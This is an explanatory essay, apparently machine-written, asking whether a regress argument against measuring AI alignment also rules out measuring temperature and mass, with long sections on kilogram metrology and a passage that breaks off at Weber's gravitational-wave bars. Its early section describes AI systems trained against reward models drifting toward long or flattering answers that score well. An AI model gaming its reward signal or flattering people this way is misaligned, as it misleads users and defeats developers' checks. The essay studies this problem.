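# Whether the gold-standard regress argument proves too much against all empirical measurement

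## The regress argument and the charge that it proves too much

The gold-standard regress argument is a sceptical argument about measurement in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A gold standard is a measure that people treat as correct when judging other measures. According to the argument, researchers can check a measure of alignment only against a better one, and every gold standard is itself imperfect and needs a further standard, so the checking never ends in knowledge. The obvious objection is that thermometers and weighing scales are in the same position, and they work. If the argument were sound, it would also rule out measuring temperature or mass, so it must contain a mistake.

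Here, the target is what one wants to know or bring about, such as the temperature of a room, a patient's illness, or what people intend an AI system to do. A proxy is a measure that stands in for the target but may not match it.

### Reward models and Goodhart's law

The argument matters to people who build AI systems because they train those systems on proxies. Nobody can write "what people intend" as a formula, so developers commonly ask people to mark which of two answers from an AI system they prefer. They then train a separate model, called a reward model, to turn these judgements into a score, and they adjust the original system over many rounds so that its answers score higher. This training strongly optimizes the score, which is only a proxy for what people intend. If some answers score well because they are long or flattering, the training will tend to produce more long and flattering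 answers.

Economists ran into a similar problem in the 1970s. In a first-person account that circulates online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalled that central banks began using the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation early in that decade. Each country picked the monetary aggregate (a way of counting the money in circulation) whose relationship with nominal incomes had so far been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would account for some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the very aggregates the central banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". Central Banking's *Lifetime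 achievement Charles Goodhart* gives the same wording from the conference paper.

The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published in 1997. By "target" she means a goal that people must hit; in this report's vocabulary, her sentence is about a proxy that people optimize. The new wording made the law much broader. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Dan Davies complains that Goodhart was talking about the link between something easy to steer and the thing the bank cared about, and that the popular version loses this. Davies notes that a thermostat both measures the temperature and aims at it, without making temperature a bad measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections likewise remains a very good measure of progress for anyone trying to eradicate smallpox.

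Goodhart called his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and he qualified it with "tend to". His remark is therefore not enough to support an argument that requires the law to hold for every proxy in every case.

### Three premises and two conclusions

Stated as exactly as its informal sources allow, the regress argument has three premises.

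(1) To tell whether a measure tracks its target, one needs a standard closer to the target.

(2) Every available standard is itself a proxy.

(3) Optimizing against any proxy finds the places where it departs from the target.

Two different conclusions come out of these, and discussions of the subject often slide from one to the other.

The strong conclusion is that nobody can know of any measure that it tracks its target. It follows from (1) and (2) alone if we read (1) strictly, so that checking a measure requires a standard known to be closer to the target. The standard must be known to be closer because a better standard is no help if nobody can recognise it as better. By (2), that standard is also a proxy, so the belief that it is closer is a belief about how well a proxy tracks the target, which by (1) requires yet another standard. The same is true of every standard in the chain. The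 argument doesn't depend on optimization, so it applies to a kitchen thermometer as much as to a reward model.

The weak conclusion is that nobody can know that a measure will keep tracking its target while someone optimizes a system against it. This conclusion depends on (3), but it is compatible with the measure having been sound at first. For example, a developer might compare a reward model's scores with careful human judgements on ten thousand answers and find close agreement. Those answers came from the system before training. Training then moves the system towards different answers, and if (3) is right, it moves towards those where the score and the target diverge. The developer can collect fresh judgements, but by (2) those are also a proxy, and once the developer uses them to correct the reward model, training optimizes against them too.

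The strong conclusion implies the weak one, which covers fewer cases, but not vice versa. The weak conclusion has separate support in (3), so it could still hold even if the strong one were completely refuted.

Part of (3) is arithmetic. Suppose that a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, and that both follow the same bell curve centered on zero. If an answer scores 4, the best guess is that 2 points come from quality and 2 from error. If it scores 8, the best guess is 4 points from each. Selecting harder for high scores therefore widens the expected gap between score and quality. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant 2018) distinguishes several ways in which heavy use of a metric makes further optimization useless or harmful. Selection of this kind is the mildest. In others, an agent with a stake in the metric manipulates it.

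In the same arithmetic, real quality rose from 2 to 4 while the gap widened, so a growing departure from the target is compatible with steady improvement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimization ends up doing harm depends on how common very large errors are. So even if (3) is true, it supports a conclusion about what people can know about a measure under pressure, and does not by itself show that systems trained on proxies get worse.

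### "Recursive Goodhart's Law"

The regress entered discussions of AI through "Recursive Goodhart's Law", a short post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. The post starts from the difficulty of explaining why Goodhart's law is bad news to someone who does not already think so. Any explanation has to show that the results come out worse, which requires a standard for judging results, and any such standard, "when examined closely enough, has Goodhart problems of its own". A worked example has the same problem. Alice's cautious strategy may win more dollars than Bob's strategy of calculating the best possible outcome, but we can conclude that caution is better only by treating dollars as the one true target.

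nostalgebraist was asking how one could justify caution about optimization to a sceptic, which is a narrower question than the one the regress argument raises. The extension to a general claim about knowledge came largely from readers. Kaj_Sotala (2020) posted an extract on LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI alignment took place, and the comments contain most of the points that anyone has since made for or against the argument.

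Brendan Long, a commenter, thought the post skipped a step. Goodhart's law, as he understood it, is about how hard it is to specify a measurable goal that matches the true one, which is no reason to doubt that a true one exists. His example was a COVID-19 charity that has to reduce official case numbers and spends its money bribing people not to report cases. He argued that the donor's goal, fewer actual cases by acceptable means, is still well defined but impossible to measure. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that the post was missing a step but defended the idea behind it. He replied that when people point to a "true goal" and a "proxy", they have probably written down two proxies of differing quality, which is almost the final form of premise (2).

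Long's objection is weaker than it might seem, since he concedes that the real target can't be measured, and (2) requires nothing more. Kaj_Sotala replied to the rest of the objection that fewer COVID cases is probably a stand-in for something else, such as preventing deaths or helping society, and that tracing these goals back is likely to lead to something that is no longer well defined. David Manheim, who co-wrote the paper on variants of Goodhart's law, described that situation as a different problem, like that of a child in a sweet shop who has one dollar and wants everything. No metric for choosing what to buy will make the child happy, because the problem lies in what the child wants. If "what people intend an AI system to do" has the same problem, then even a perfect chain of standards would not lead to a well-defined target.

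The most serious challenge to the strong conclusion came from a commenter called Dagon, who accepted that every practical metric is only a proxy but did not think much followed from this. Dagon wrote that working out the range and context in which a measurement is good enough "takes work, but is generally achievable". Dagon is asking where and how far a measure can be trusted, rather than whether it has been certified once and for all. This amounts to asking for bounded confidence, meaning a claim that a result lies within stated limits under stated conditions, which a person can have without reaching the end of the chain.

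Dagon gave no worked case, though, and said the claim held "in the real world; perhaps not for theoretical AI work". That exception should be taken seriously because a measure is good enough only under certain conditions, and optimization changes conditions. The developer with ten thousand checked answers had found such conditions, and then trained the system out of them. So Dagon's reply is strong against the strong conclusion but, as it stands, does little against the weak one.

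Another comment in the thread disputes (3). A student writing as betulaster had confessed to a professor that he passed exams by studying the patterns in old papers. The professor was unbothered and said that a well-made exam allows only cheating so clever that the cheater could have passed honestly. This is only one anecdote, but the mechanism is real enough. Where exploiting the gaps in a proxy takes more effort than doing the task properly, pressure on the proxy produces what it was meant to measure. The word "any" in (3) is therefore too strong, and a defender of the argument has to show that the proxies in use for AI systems are not like the professor's exam.

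### A regress that ends without a foundation

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026 preprint) gives a version of the regress that does not depend on the length of the chain of checking, so pointing out that real chains are short does not avoid it. The paper models an evaluator, whether a person or an AI system, by the distinctions it can draw, meaning which pairs of inputs look different to it and which look the same. Those distinctions limit whatever the evaluator establishes about a system. Certifying that they are fine enough for the job would take a sharper evaluator, which has limits too.

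With finitely many possible inputs there are only finitely many degrees of sharpness, so the series must stop. In principle, there is a sharpest possible evaluator, one that distinguishes every input from every other. Mahran writes, "What fails is not length but grounding." Nothing shows that any actual evaluator is that sharp, and anyone who claimed that one was would be a less sharp evaluator themselves.

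Mahran also explains why a more discerning supervisor does not settle the matter. A weaker party can discover that its supervisor is more discerning only if the supervisor chooses to respond differently to two inputs that the weaker party cannot tell apart. Even then, the weaker party learns only that the supervisor sees some difference, and it cannot tell whether the supervisor's answers about that difference are right. Mahran says he is not questioning whether facts obtain, only who can establish them.

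Mahran's regress uses only counterparts of (1) and (2), not (3), which exposes it to the thermometer objection. A coarse thermometer also fails to distinguish some temperatures, and checking it takes a finer instrument with limits of its own. The cases differ, however, in that the finer thermometer does not choose whether to display its extra resolution. It gives different readings for two beakers of slightly different warmth, whoever is looking.

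The regress resembles the problem of the criterion, which comes from the ancient Greek sceptics through Sextus Empiricus. To sort true appearances from false ones, a person needs a criterion. To trust the criterion, the person has to know that it picks out the true ones, which requires either a further criterion or prior knowledge of which appearances are true. So the justification goes on forever, runs in a circle, or stops at something unproved. This is the same argument that leads to the strong conclusion, with "appearance" in place of "measure", and philosophers have known about it for two thousand years without giving up on knowledge. One common response also appears in the LessWrong thread, where a commenter brought up Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship at sea, plank by plank. But the ancient problem contains nothing like (3), because appearances do not change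 to meet the criterion.

### What it means to prove too much

An argument proves too much when its reasoning would equally establish something known to be false. The blog post *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of someone who says that you cannot be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. You answer that nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either, yet it is perfectly reasonable not to believe in Bigfoot. Your answer shows that disbelief can be reasonable even when nobody can disprove the claim, but it leaves open whether God exists.

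Mizrahi (2013), in *On Proving Too Much*, observes that people mean at least three different things by the charge and urges anyone who makes it to say which they mean. The meaning that fits here concerns parallel arguments. If a second argument has the same form as the first but a plainly false conclusion, then either the form is invalid or one of the second argument's premises is false. If the premises of the two arguments must be true or false together, the first argument is also unsound.

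By a parallel argument, nobody can know that any thermometer tracks temperature, because checking one requires a better thermometer, and every better thermometer is a physical device with errors of its own. Yet people do measure temperature. Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, do so through chains of calibration with stated uncertainties.

A defender of the regress can reply that nobody knows the temperature, if knowing requires a guarantee that rests on no assumptions. That is true, but it concedes that the argument applies to all measurement. If the strong conclusion rules out only that kind of knowledge, it gives no reason to trust an alignment evaluation less than a bathroom scale. To give such a reason, the defender has to show that alignment evaluations lack something that thermometers have.

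The charge can also go too far, a point made in the title of one online post, *Arguments that arguments prove too much often prove too much*. Showing that an argument fails does not show which step is wrong, and its defenders may be able to fix that step. Both sides can use two tests from a Northern Arizona University course page on analogies. The first is whether the conclusion really fails in the parallel case. The second is whether, if it does, any of the differences between the two cases matter to the reasoning.

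Under these tests, each side of the regress dispute has something to show. The objector must produce a case in which the premises hold and measurement still works. Davies's smallpox example is weaker here than it looks. Infections are what the campaign aims to reduce, so they are hardly a proxy for its goal. In practice officials count *reported* infections, and that count would quickly become unreliable if Long's bribing charity were in charge. The thermostat example has a similar weakness, because a thermostat works when nobody in the room is trying to change the reading. If a tenant who wants more heat puts an ice pack on the sensor, the reading will stay low while the flat gets hot.

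The defender has to name a premise that is true of alignment and false of the objector's case. Saying that AI systems are complicated or that the stakes are high doesn't answer the objection, because neither fact supports any of the three premises.

Two differences look like serious candidates. One is the presence of an adaptive optimizer, a process that responds to a measurement by changing the thing measured to improve the reading, as in the example of the tenant with the ice pack. Training against a reward model is such a process, unlike heating a beaker of water. This difference bears on (3), so it could rescue the weak conclusion but not the strong one.

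The other is the lack of a physical referent, a quantity in the physical world that instruments working on different principles can measure. Temperature expands mercury and also changes the electrical resistance of platinum. If instruments this different agree, that is evidence that they are measuring something real, even when none is known to be more accurate than the others. That would make (1) false for temperature. It is far from clear whether anything comparable exists for "what people intend". If nothing does, (1) might hold for alignment, and the strong conclusion could return in a restricted form.

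The nine cases that follow vary these two differences separately. Temperature has a physical referent and no adaptive optimizer. Exhaust emissions are also physical, and in most cars nothing adapts to the official emissions test, but some manufacturers sold diesel cars whose software recognised it. A scale for the symptoms of depression has no single physical quantity behind it, but the illness does not adapt to the questionnaire. Reward models combine adaptation with the lack of a physical referent. If measurement fails only where something adapts to it, then the failure depends on (3), and the weak conclusion is the one worth defending. If measurement also fails where nothing adapts but the physical referent is missing, then the problem already arises with (1) and (2).

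## Temperature and mass: measuring without a perfect standard

The first people to build thermometers had nothing to check them against. A typical thermometer was a glass tube of mercury, alcohol or air, and the user read the temperature from how far the fluid had expanded. This gives a sensible scale only if the fluid expands evenly, by the same volume for each degree. To test whether mercury does, one would have to warm it by equal steps of temperature and watch the column, but nobody could tell that two steps were equal without a thermometer. Trying other fluids doesn't settle the matter, because they disagree. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, reports the physicist Ernst Mach's observation that fluids expand at different rates, and that the rates are not proportional to one another. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that match at two temperatures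 can therefore differ in between. Mach thought there was no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people chose one as the standard by convention.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without knowing any true temperatures. He checked whether instruments of the same type agreed. If two mercury thermometers made with different glass give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without a better thermometer. Some fluids gave more reproducible results than others, and Tal notes that air was chosen as the standard in the mid-nineteenth century on the basis of such experiments. The choice was less arbitrary than Mach's description suggests.

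Self-consistency can show that a type of thermometer is unreliable, but not that the types that pass are accurate. Air thermometers could all agree with each other and still be uneven in the same way. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, has explained how thermometry improved anyway, in an account that *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac 2019) retells. People began with the feeling of warmth. They noticed that fluids expand roughly in line with it, and built thermoscopes, which show only whether one thing is warmer than another. They then used the thermoscope to correct the sensation that had justified it. Caves, for example, feel warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the opposite. Numbered thermometers came next and let people compare readings across instruments. In each round, which Chang calls an epistemic iteration, people use an existing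 standard to build a better instrument and then use that instrument to correct the standard.

Scientists can also break a particular circle by using a different kind of instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. This looks circular because the thermometer relies on mercury expanding, but scientists can first calibrate it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't rely on thermal expansion.

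Mass allows a more exact test of this reply to the regress argument, because the laboratories that measure it publish their known errors and compare results every few years.

### From the Planck constant to a laboratory scale

Calibrating an instrument means relating its readings to the values of a reference and stating the uncertainty of both. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines metrological traceability in terms of calibration. A result is traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference and each calibration contributes to the uncertainty. A note to the definition adds that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose or that nobody has made a mistake.

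For mass, the chain starts from a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature that relates the energy of a photon to its frequency. Since 20 May 2019, the definition of the kilogram has set this value at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Laboratories need an experiment to connect the constant with the mass of an actual object. Metrologists call this a realization of the kilogram.

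The *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025), from the international committee responsible, the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), describes the two methods in use. A Kibble balance compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force, which quantum electrical standards tie to the Planck constant. In the X-ray crystal density method, scientists use the Planck constant to calculate the mass of one silicon atom, then in effect count the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere cut from a single silicon crystal.

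The next link is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, or BIPM, near Paris, which keeps twelve working standards made of platinum-iridium. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, describe how the bureau uses them. It uses six of the cylinders throughout the year to calibrate the standards of national institutes. It uses three others once a year to check those six, and the last three only once every five years, after cleaning and washing, to check the second group. Handling can change a cylinder's mass, and because the bureau handles some cylinders much more than others, such a change shows up as a growing difference between them.

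A national institute with a calibrated standard can then calibrate a commercial laboratory's reference weights. The commercial laboratory calibrates a one-kilogram weight for a customer, who puts it on a laboratory scale to see what the scale reads.

### An error budget

Each of these steps adds some error. An error budget lists the known sources of error, the size of each, and their combined effect. The figures below are illustrative, except for the 20 micrograms in the first row, which is official. A microgram (µg) is a billionth of a kilogram.

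| Source of error | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| The kilogram as the BIPM passes it on | 20 µg |
| Comparison of the national standard with the BIPM's | 5 µg |
| Calibration of the customer's weight | 30 µg |
| Reading of the laboratory scale | 50 µg |

If errors follow a bell curve, about two results in three lie within one standard uncertainty of the right value, and about 95 in 100 lie within two. Independent errors partly cancel, because one is often high when another is low, so their uncertainties combine as the root of the sum of their squares: √(20² + 5² + 30² + 50²) = √3825, or about 62 µg, compared with 105 µg if they were simply added.

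The regress argument is about the standard at the top of the chain, which is always imperfect. But even if the kilogram from the BIPM had no uncertainty, the total uncertainty would fall only from 62 µg to 59 µg, because most of it comes from the scale itself. A user who can accept an uncertainty of 62 µg therefore has no reason to wait for a perfect standard.

The calculation assumes that the four errors are independent, which may be false. Air holds up any object slightly, so an accurate weighing includes a correction for the density of the air. Suppose the commercial laboratory and the customer take this density from the same faulty table, and the table accounts for all of the error in both steps. Their errors then rise and fall together and add up to 80 µg, which brings the total to about 83 µg. Repeating the weighing a hundred times would cut random scatter to a tenth but leave this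 error unchanged. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the result because they liked it, which would make the error larger.

An error that nobody has thought of is worse, because it isn't in the uncertainty budget. When repeated results scatter more than the listed errors can explain, some laboratories add a term called dark uncertainty to cover the excess. NIST, the US national measurement institute, reduced this term for its Kibble balance from 24.3 parts per billion to 8.8 after a detailed investigation. But the term doesn't cover an error that shifts every result by the same amount, because such an error adds no scatter.

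A real uncertainty budget shows why it matters which errors are shared. In *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026) report that ten institutes each determined the mass of their own weights by experiment and sent them to the BIPM, which compared them under vacuum with a reference cylinder called A0. The position of a weight on the comparator contributed 1 µg of uncertainty, possible changes in A0 contributed another 1 µg, and statistical scatter and the weight's centre of gravity each contributed less. The combined uncertainty was 1.5 µg. Relating A0 to the Planck constant takes further steps, the largest of which contributes 10 µg, and raises the total to 12 µg.

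But the errors in those further steps are the same for every weight on the comparator, so they cancel when one weight is compared with another. For this purpose, Stock and colleagues write, the bureau's mass unit "has to be stable, but not accurate". The regress argument does not account for this possibility. The bureau can find out how much two laboratories disagree by using a reference less accurate than either claims to be.

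### Why the top of the chain is not a perfect standard

Metrology once had a gold standard that was perfect by definition. From 1889 until 2019, the kilogram was the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the International Prototype of the Kilogram. CCM points out that this definition had zero uncertainty. But the prototype could still wear or pick up dirt. Over about a century, its mass and the masses of its official copies drifted apart by tens of micrograms, and comparing them could not show which had changed. Because the prototype's mass was one kilogram by definition, scratching metal off it would have slightly increased the mass, in kilograms, of everything else.

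The prototype therefore ended the regress, but unhelpfully, since nobody can correct a standard that cannot be wrong. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, makes the same objection to operationalism, the view that a quantity is whatever a certain procedure measures. If that were true, the procedure could never be wrong, and calibration would be pointless.

The 2019 definition replaced the perfect object with experiments that can be wrong, and some evidently were. In 2017 the committee reviewed the eight measurements of the Planck constant on which the new definition would rest. Some differed by as much as four standard uncertainties, according to Stock and Davidson. If every uncertainty budget were complete and the errors followed a bell curve, two given results would differ by that much only about once in 16,000 cases. At least one laboratory must have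 overlooked or underestimated a source of error. If each country had relied on its own experiment, the kilogram would have varied between countries.

### How the committee sets the kilogram

The committee decided that everyone should use an average, which it calls the consensus value, until the experiments agree well enough. The third consensus value, in force since 1 March 2026, is 1 kilogram minus 12 micrograms, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

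The minus 12 µg is an offset from the old scale, which was based on the prototype kilogram. An object assigned exactly 1 kg on that scale is now assigned 12 µg less. The BIPM can still measure against the old scale using its working standards, because it compared them with the prototype in 2014 and has tracked their changes since. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* calls for reducing values based on the prototype by 12 µg and values based on the 2023 consensus value by 5 µg.

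The calculation starts with the three most recent comparisons of realizations. For each, the organisers average the differences between the laboratories' results and the BIPM's working standards, giving more weight to laboratories with smaller uncertainties. The averages were −18.8 µg in the 2019 comparison, −15.2 µg in 2021 and −10.7 µg in 2024. The working standards link the three comparisons, and the estimated uncertainty from any drift in their mass unit is 5 µg. The unweighted mean of the three averages is −14.9 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 4.7 µg.

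The official value, however, is −12 µg. The previous consensus value was −7 µg, so adopting −14.9 µg would have meant a change of 7.9 µg. Under the committee's rules, each change is reviewed and, if necessary, limited to 5 µg, so that the world's mass scale does not jump whenever a laboratory improves its apparatus or a new one joins. The limit was applied to this change.

The committee also chose the uncertainty of 20 µg, which it set in advance and would raise only if a statistical analysis showed the need. CCM justifies the size as typical of a mature realization experiment and large enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement.

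A sceptic could fairly call the consensus value a negotiated number, but the negotiation made the claim more modest. The limit on changes moved the official value 2.9 µg away from the statistical mean, and the stated uncertainty is 20 µg, about seven times that shift. The committee chose 20 µg over the calculated 4.7 µg because the calculation assumes that the laboratories' uncertainty budgets are correct, and the disagreement in 2017 had shown that at least some of them were wrong. The consensus value is a case of bounded confidence, and the committee set the bound partly by judgement.

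Agreement has since improved. Stock and colleagues tested the 2024 results with a chi-squared statistic, which divides each laboratory's deviation from the average by that laboratory's own uncertainty and adds up the squares. The total was 5.5, and only a total above 16.9 would have meant the results disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed. The committee will let laboratories rely on their own realizations once several conditions are met, including consistent results from at least five experiments in two consecutive comparisons.

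The set passed after one result had been excluded, though. NIM, the Chinese institute, sent two weights, and its results for them differed by 195 µg relative to the BIPM's, several times the uncertainty that NIM had stated for either. NIM looked for a fault and found none. One of the weights may have lost mass between two weighings, but the cause is unknown. NIM agreed to withdraw the result for that weight. If NIM had sent only that weight, its result would have added more than 20 to the total, and the set would have failed. The exclusion was reasonable, since comparison with the other weight showed that something had gone wrong. But the 5.5 measures the agreement among the results that remained after NIM withdrew a plainly bad one.

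### Whether agreeing instruments can share an error

All of this checking compares one fallible result with another. The philosopher Eran Tal has argued that accuracy can't be anything more than this. Nobody could apply the traditional definition of accuracy, closeness to the true value, because nobody has access to the true value apart from measurement. Tal and others prefer an alternative, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a result is accurate to the extent that the values one could reasonably assign, given the data and what is known about the instruments, lie close together.

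Models are central to this view. To get a mass from the raw reading of a Kibble balance, scientists need a model of the apparatus that covers factors such as the local strength of gravity and the alignment of the coil. They use the model to correct the reading and work out how wrong the corrected value might be. Jalloh sets out Tal's three conditions for a successful calibration. Scientists must model both instruments as measuring the same quantity, correct each instrument's readings for the errors included in its model, and find that the corrected results agree within the limits that the models predict.

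No condition can be tested without assuming the others. In a passage Jalloh quotes, Tal agrees that checking separately whether two instruments measure the same quantity "would require yet another calibration, leading to an infinite regress". Tal, whose account of how measurement works is the leading one, therefore accepts this part of the regress argument. His coherentist response is that the justification comes from how well instruments, models and theory fit together, rather than from any one of them.

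The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the worry that a common bias might affect all of a set of inaccurate measurements, so that their agreement would not be a sign of truth. This is a practical problem in the kilogram comparison. The institute in Chinese Taipei took part with a silicon sphere, but measured only the thin layer on the sphere's surface. For the sphere's volume and the crystal's properties, it relied on values from PTB, the German institute, which also calibrated the samples used in the surface measurements. If PTB's values are wrong, both institutes' results will be wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and a Kibble balance.

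An error at PTB went unnoticed through two comparisons. To find the mass of the layer on its spheres, PTB measured the X-rays the layer gives off and fitted a curve to the spectrum. Stock and colleagues report that the fitting was sometimes unstable and overestimated the background, so that PTB found too little oxygen. Correcting this raised the calculated mass of the layers by about 14 µg. Old data suggest that a similar error affected PTB's results in 2019 and 2021.

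PTB could not have discovered this by repeating its measurement. It obtained −39.9 µg in 2019 and −46.3 µg in 2021, which agree well given an uncertainty of 13 or 14 µg. But the Canadian institute, NRC, which uses a Kibble balance, obtained +3.8 µg in 2021, a gap of 50 µg with a combined uncertainty of only 18 µg. CCM says that laboratories have been making a concerted effort to find out why their results disagree. After PTB revised its analysis, the gap in the 2024 comparison was 28 µg. Nobody had a better kilogram with which to show PTB that it was wrong, but the disagreement between comparable laboratories was enough reason to look for an error, and PTB found one in its own spectra.

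Laboratories search harder for errors when their results disagree than when they agree, so they are more likely to find errors that push results apart than errors that push them together. An error that brings PTB's result closer to the others might therefore remain. PTB's two weights have also given slightly different results in all three comparisons, and a search in 2023 and 2024 found no clear cause.

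Isaac offers a stronger answer to the worry about shared error. He accepts that theory and measurement depend on each other, but denies that this cuts measurement off from the world. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin calculated it from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a fluid. Robert Millikan derived it from the electric charge on drops of oil, in an experiment where Brownian motion was only a nuisance. Other physicists used the radiation from hot bodies and the blue of the sky. All of them assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement can't be independent evidence for that. But none of them assumed a value for the constant, and their results were similar.

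Isaac also argues from precision. Biologists can redraw a category when a creature doesn't fit it, but someone who measures with numbers can't do the same, because the distance between 3.1 and 3.2 was fixed before the experiment began. Measurements of Avogadro's constant have gone from two or three significant figures to more than nine, and no convention could have produced that if the quantity being measured were not stable in nature. Isaac concludes that successful measurement reveals fixed points in the world, such as the boiling point of water, even if later scientists completely change their theory of what those points are.

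Isaac calls this evidence "incontrovertible", which goes too far, because very different methods could all be wrong by the same amount, however unlikely that is. His argument is stronger the more the methods differ, and the kilogram comparison shows that apparently separate experiments can share inputs. Still, it is hard to see what error could affect a silicon sphere and a Kibble balance equally, since they share little beyond the Planck constant and the comparator at the BIPM. Their agreement to within a few parts in a hundred million is very good evidence that both are measuring mass.

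Jalloh identifies a limit to this kind of support. Scientists often calibrate a new instrument in the range where an old one works and then use it beyond that range, such as below the freezing point of mercury. An error might be negligible in the shared range but large outside it, where there is nothing to check the new instrument against. His remedy is dimensional analysis, which requires both sides of an equation in physics to have the same dimensions, so that a mass can equal a mass but not a force. Scientists can check this without knowing how a particular gauge works, which gives them some independent evidence that two instruments measure the same thing. As Jalloh says, however, this is only a necessary condition. Torque and energy, for example, are different quantities with the same dimensions. PTB's figure for the surface layer was wrong even though it was correctly expressed as a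 mass.

This gap also matters for the weak conclusion of the regress argument, because training takes an AI system outside the range of answers on which its developer checked the reward model. Physicists face the same problem when they extend a scale, but they choose when to extend it and can usually do so a little at a time. Even so, they sometimes disagree about whether a calibration is valid in a new setting, as they did over early claims to have detected gravitational waves.

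### How often the stated limits are too narrow

Bounded confidence is useful only if the bounds are about right, and historical studies suggest that they are often too narrow. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past measurements of physical constants with later, better values and found that scientists had consistently underestimated their errors. David Bailey's *Not Normal* (2017) examined repeated measurements of the same quantities in physics, medicine and other fields, and found that large disagreements were far more common than a bell curve with the stated uncertainties would predict.

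The kilogram partly fits this pattern. The eight results of 2017 failed the consistency test. In 2021, the 50 µg gap between PTB and NRC was almost three times its uncertainty, although one gap that large is less surprising among the 36 pairs formed by nine laboratories than it would be in a single pair. PTB's error was about as large as its stated uncertainty. But the ten results of 2024 agree somewhat better than expected from their uncertainties, and every experiment in more than one of the three comparisons gave consistent results across them.

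A stated uncertainty is therefore not a guarantee, because an uncertainty budget includes only the errors that somebody thought of, and people miss some. The regress argument is right about this much, since the bound is itself an estimate that might be wrong, and checking it takes further measurements. But the usual result is a wider bound. If the consensus value were wrong by 50 µg, two and a half times its stated uncertainty, it would be a scandal in metrology, but a chemist weighing out a kilogram to the nearest milligram would not notice.

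Henrion and Fischhoff could tell that the old limits were too narrow only because later measurements were better. If the strong conclusion were true, nobody could know that the later values were closer to the truth, and their finding would have no basis. So a sceptic who cites the finding as evidence against measurement has to accept that measurement improves.

### The premise that metrologists reject

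Premise (2) of the regress argument, that every available standard is itself a proxy, is true of mass. No laboratory has a perfect kilogram, and none has claimed to have one since 2019.

Metrologists reject premise (1), at least in the strict form that the strong conclusion needs, which says that checking a measure requires a standard already known to be closer to the target. Regnault had no such standard when he found that some types of thermometer disagreed among themselves. Neither did the BIPM when it compared ten realizations using a reference that had to be stable but not accurate, or PTB when it found the missing oxygen. In each case people learned that a measure was off, and sometimes by how much, from instruments they had no prior reason to rank above it. Premise (1) is true in the looser sense that checking a measure requires something else to compare it with, but this can be another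 imperfect instrument, so the looser premise does not start a regress.

This way of checking has two requirements. The instruments must go wrong for different reasons, which is why a Kibble balance is a better check on a silicon sphere than another silicon sphere would be. The quantity being measured must also stay constant, or change in ways that people can track, during the comparison. A metal cylinder meets both requirements easily, because it has a single mass that very different experiments can determine, and that mass does not depend on who is weighing it.

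## Gravitational waves: when the calibration itself is disputed

When ten laboratories compared their kilograms, nobody doubted that each weight had a mass. Around 1970, physicists had a more basic disagreement about whether their instruments were detecting anything at all. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts gravitational waves, ripples in space that slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Nobody had detected one when Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced in 1969 that he was picking up several a day.

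### Weber's bars

Weber's detector was a large aluminium bar hanging from a wire in a vacuum. A passing wave should set the bar ringing, and crystals attached to it turn the vibration into an electrical signal. But heat also makes a bar vibrate, so Weber ran two bars far apart and looked for moments when both signals crossed a threshold together. Some of these coincidences happen by chance. To estimate how many, he could shift one record in time against the other and count again, since a passing wave wouldn't line up in the shifted records. His evidence was that the unshifted records had more coincidences than the shifted ones.

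The conference paper *Detection of gravitational radiation* reports that the claim also rested on an apparent link between the coincidences and the position of the stars. The coincidences peaked every 24 hours, when the detectors pointed towards the centre of the galaxy. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, points out that this should have counted against Weber. The Earth does not absorb gravitational waves, so a source at the centre of the galaxy should produce a peak every 12 hours, both when it is overhead and when it is on the opposite side of the Earth. The pattern later disappeared from the data.

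Weber also reported far too many pulses, about a thousand times the rate that physicists expected from general relativity. Levine and Garwin (1975), in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*, explain that if the pulses came from our own galaxy, each would have used up a large fraction of the mass of a sun. The galaxy would have lost much of its mass within 100 million years, yet it is about 10 billion years old. Weber's results were still credible enough for other groups to build detectors, but six experiments found nothing.

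### The experimenters' regress

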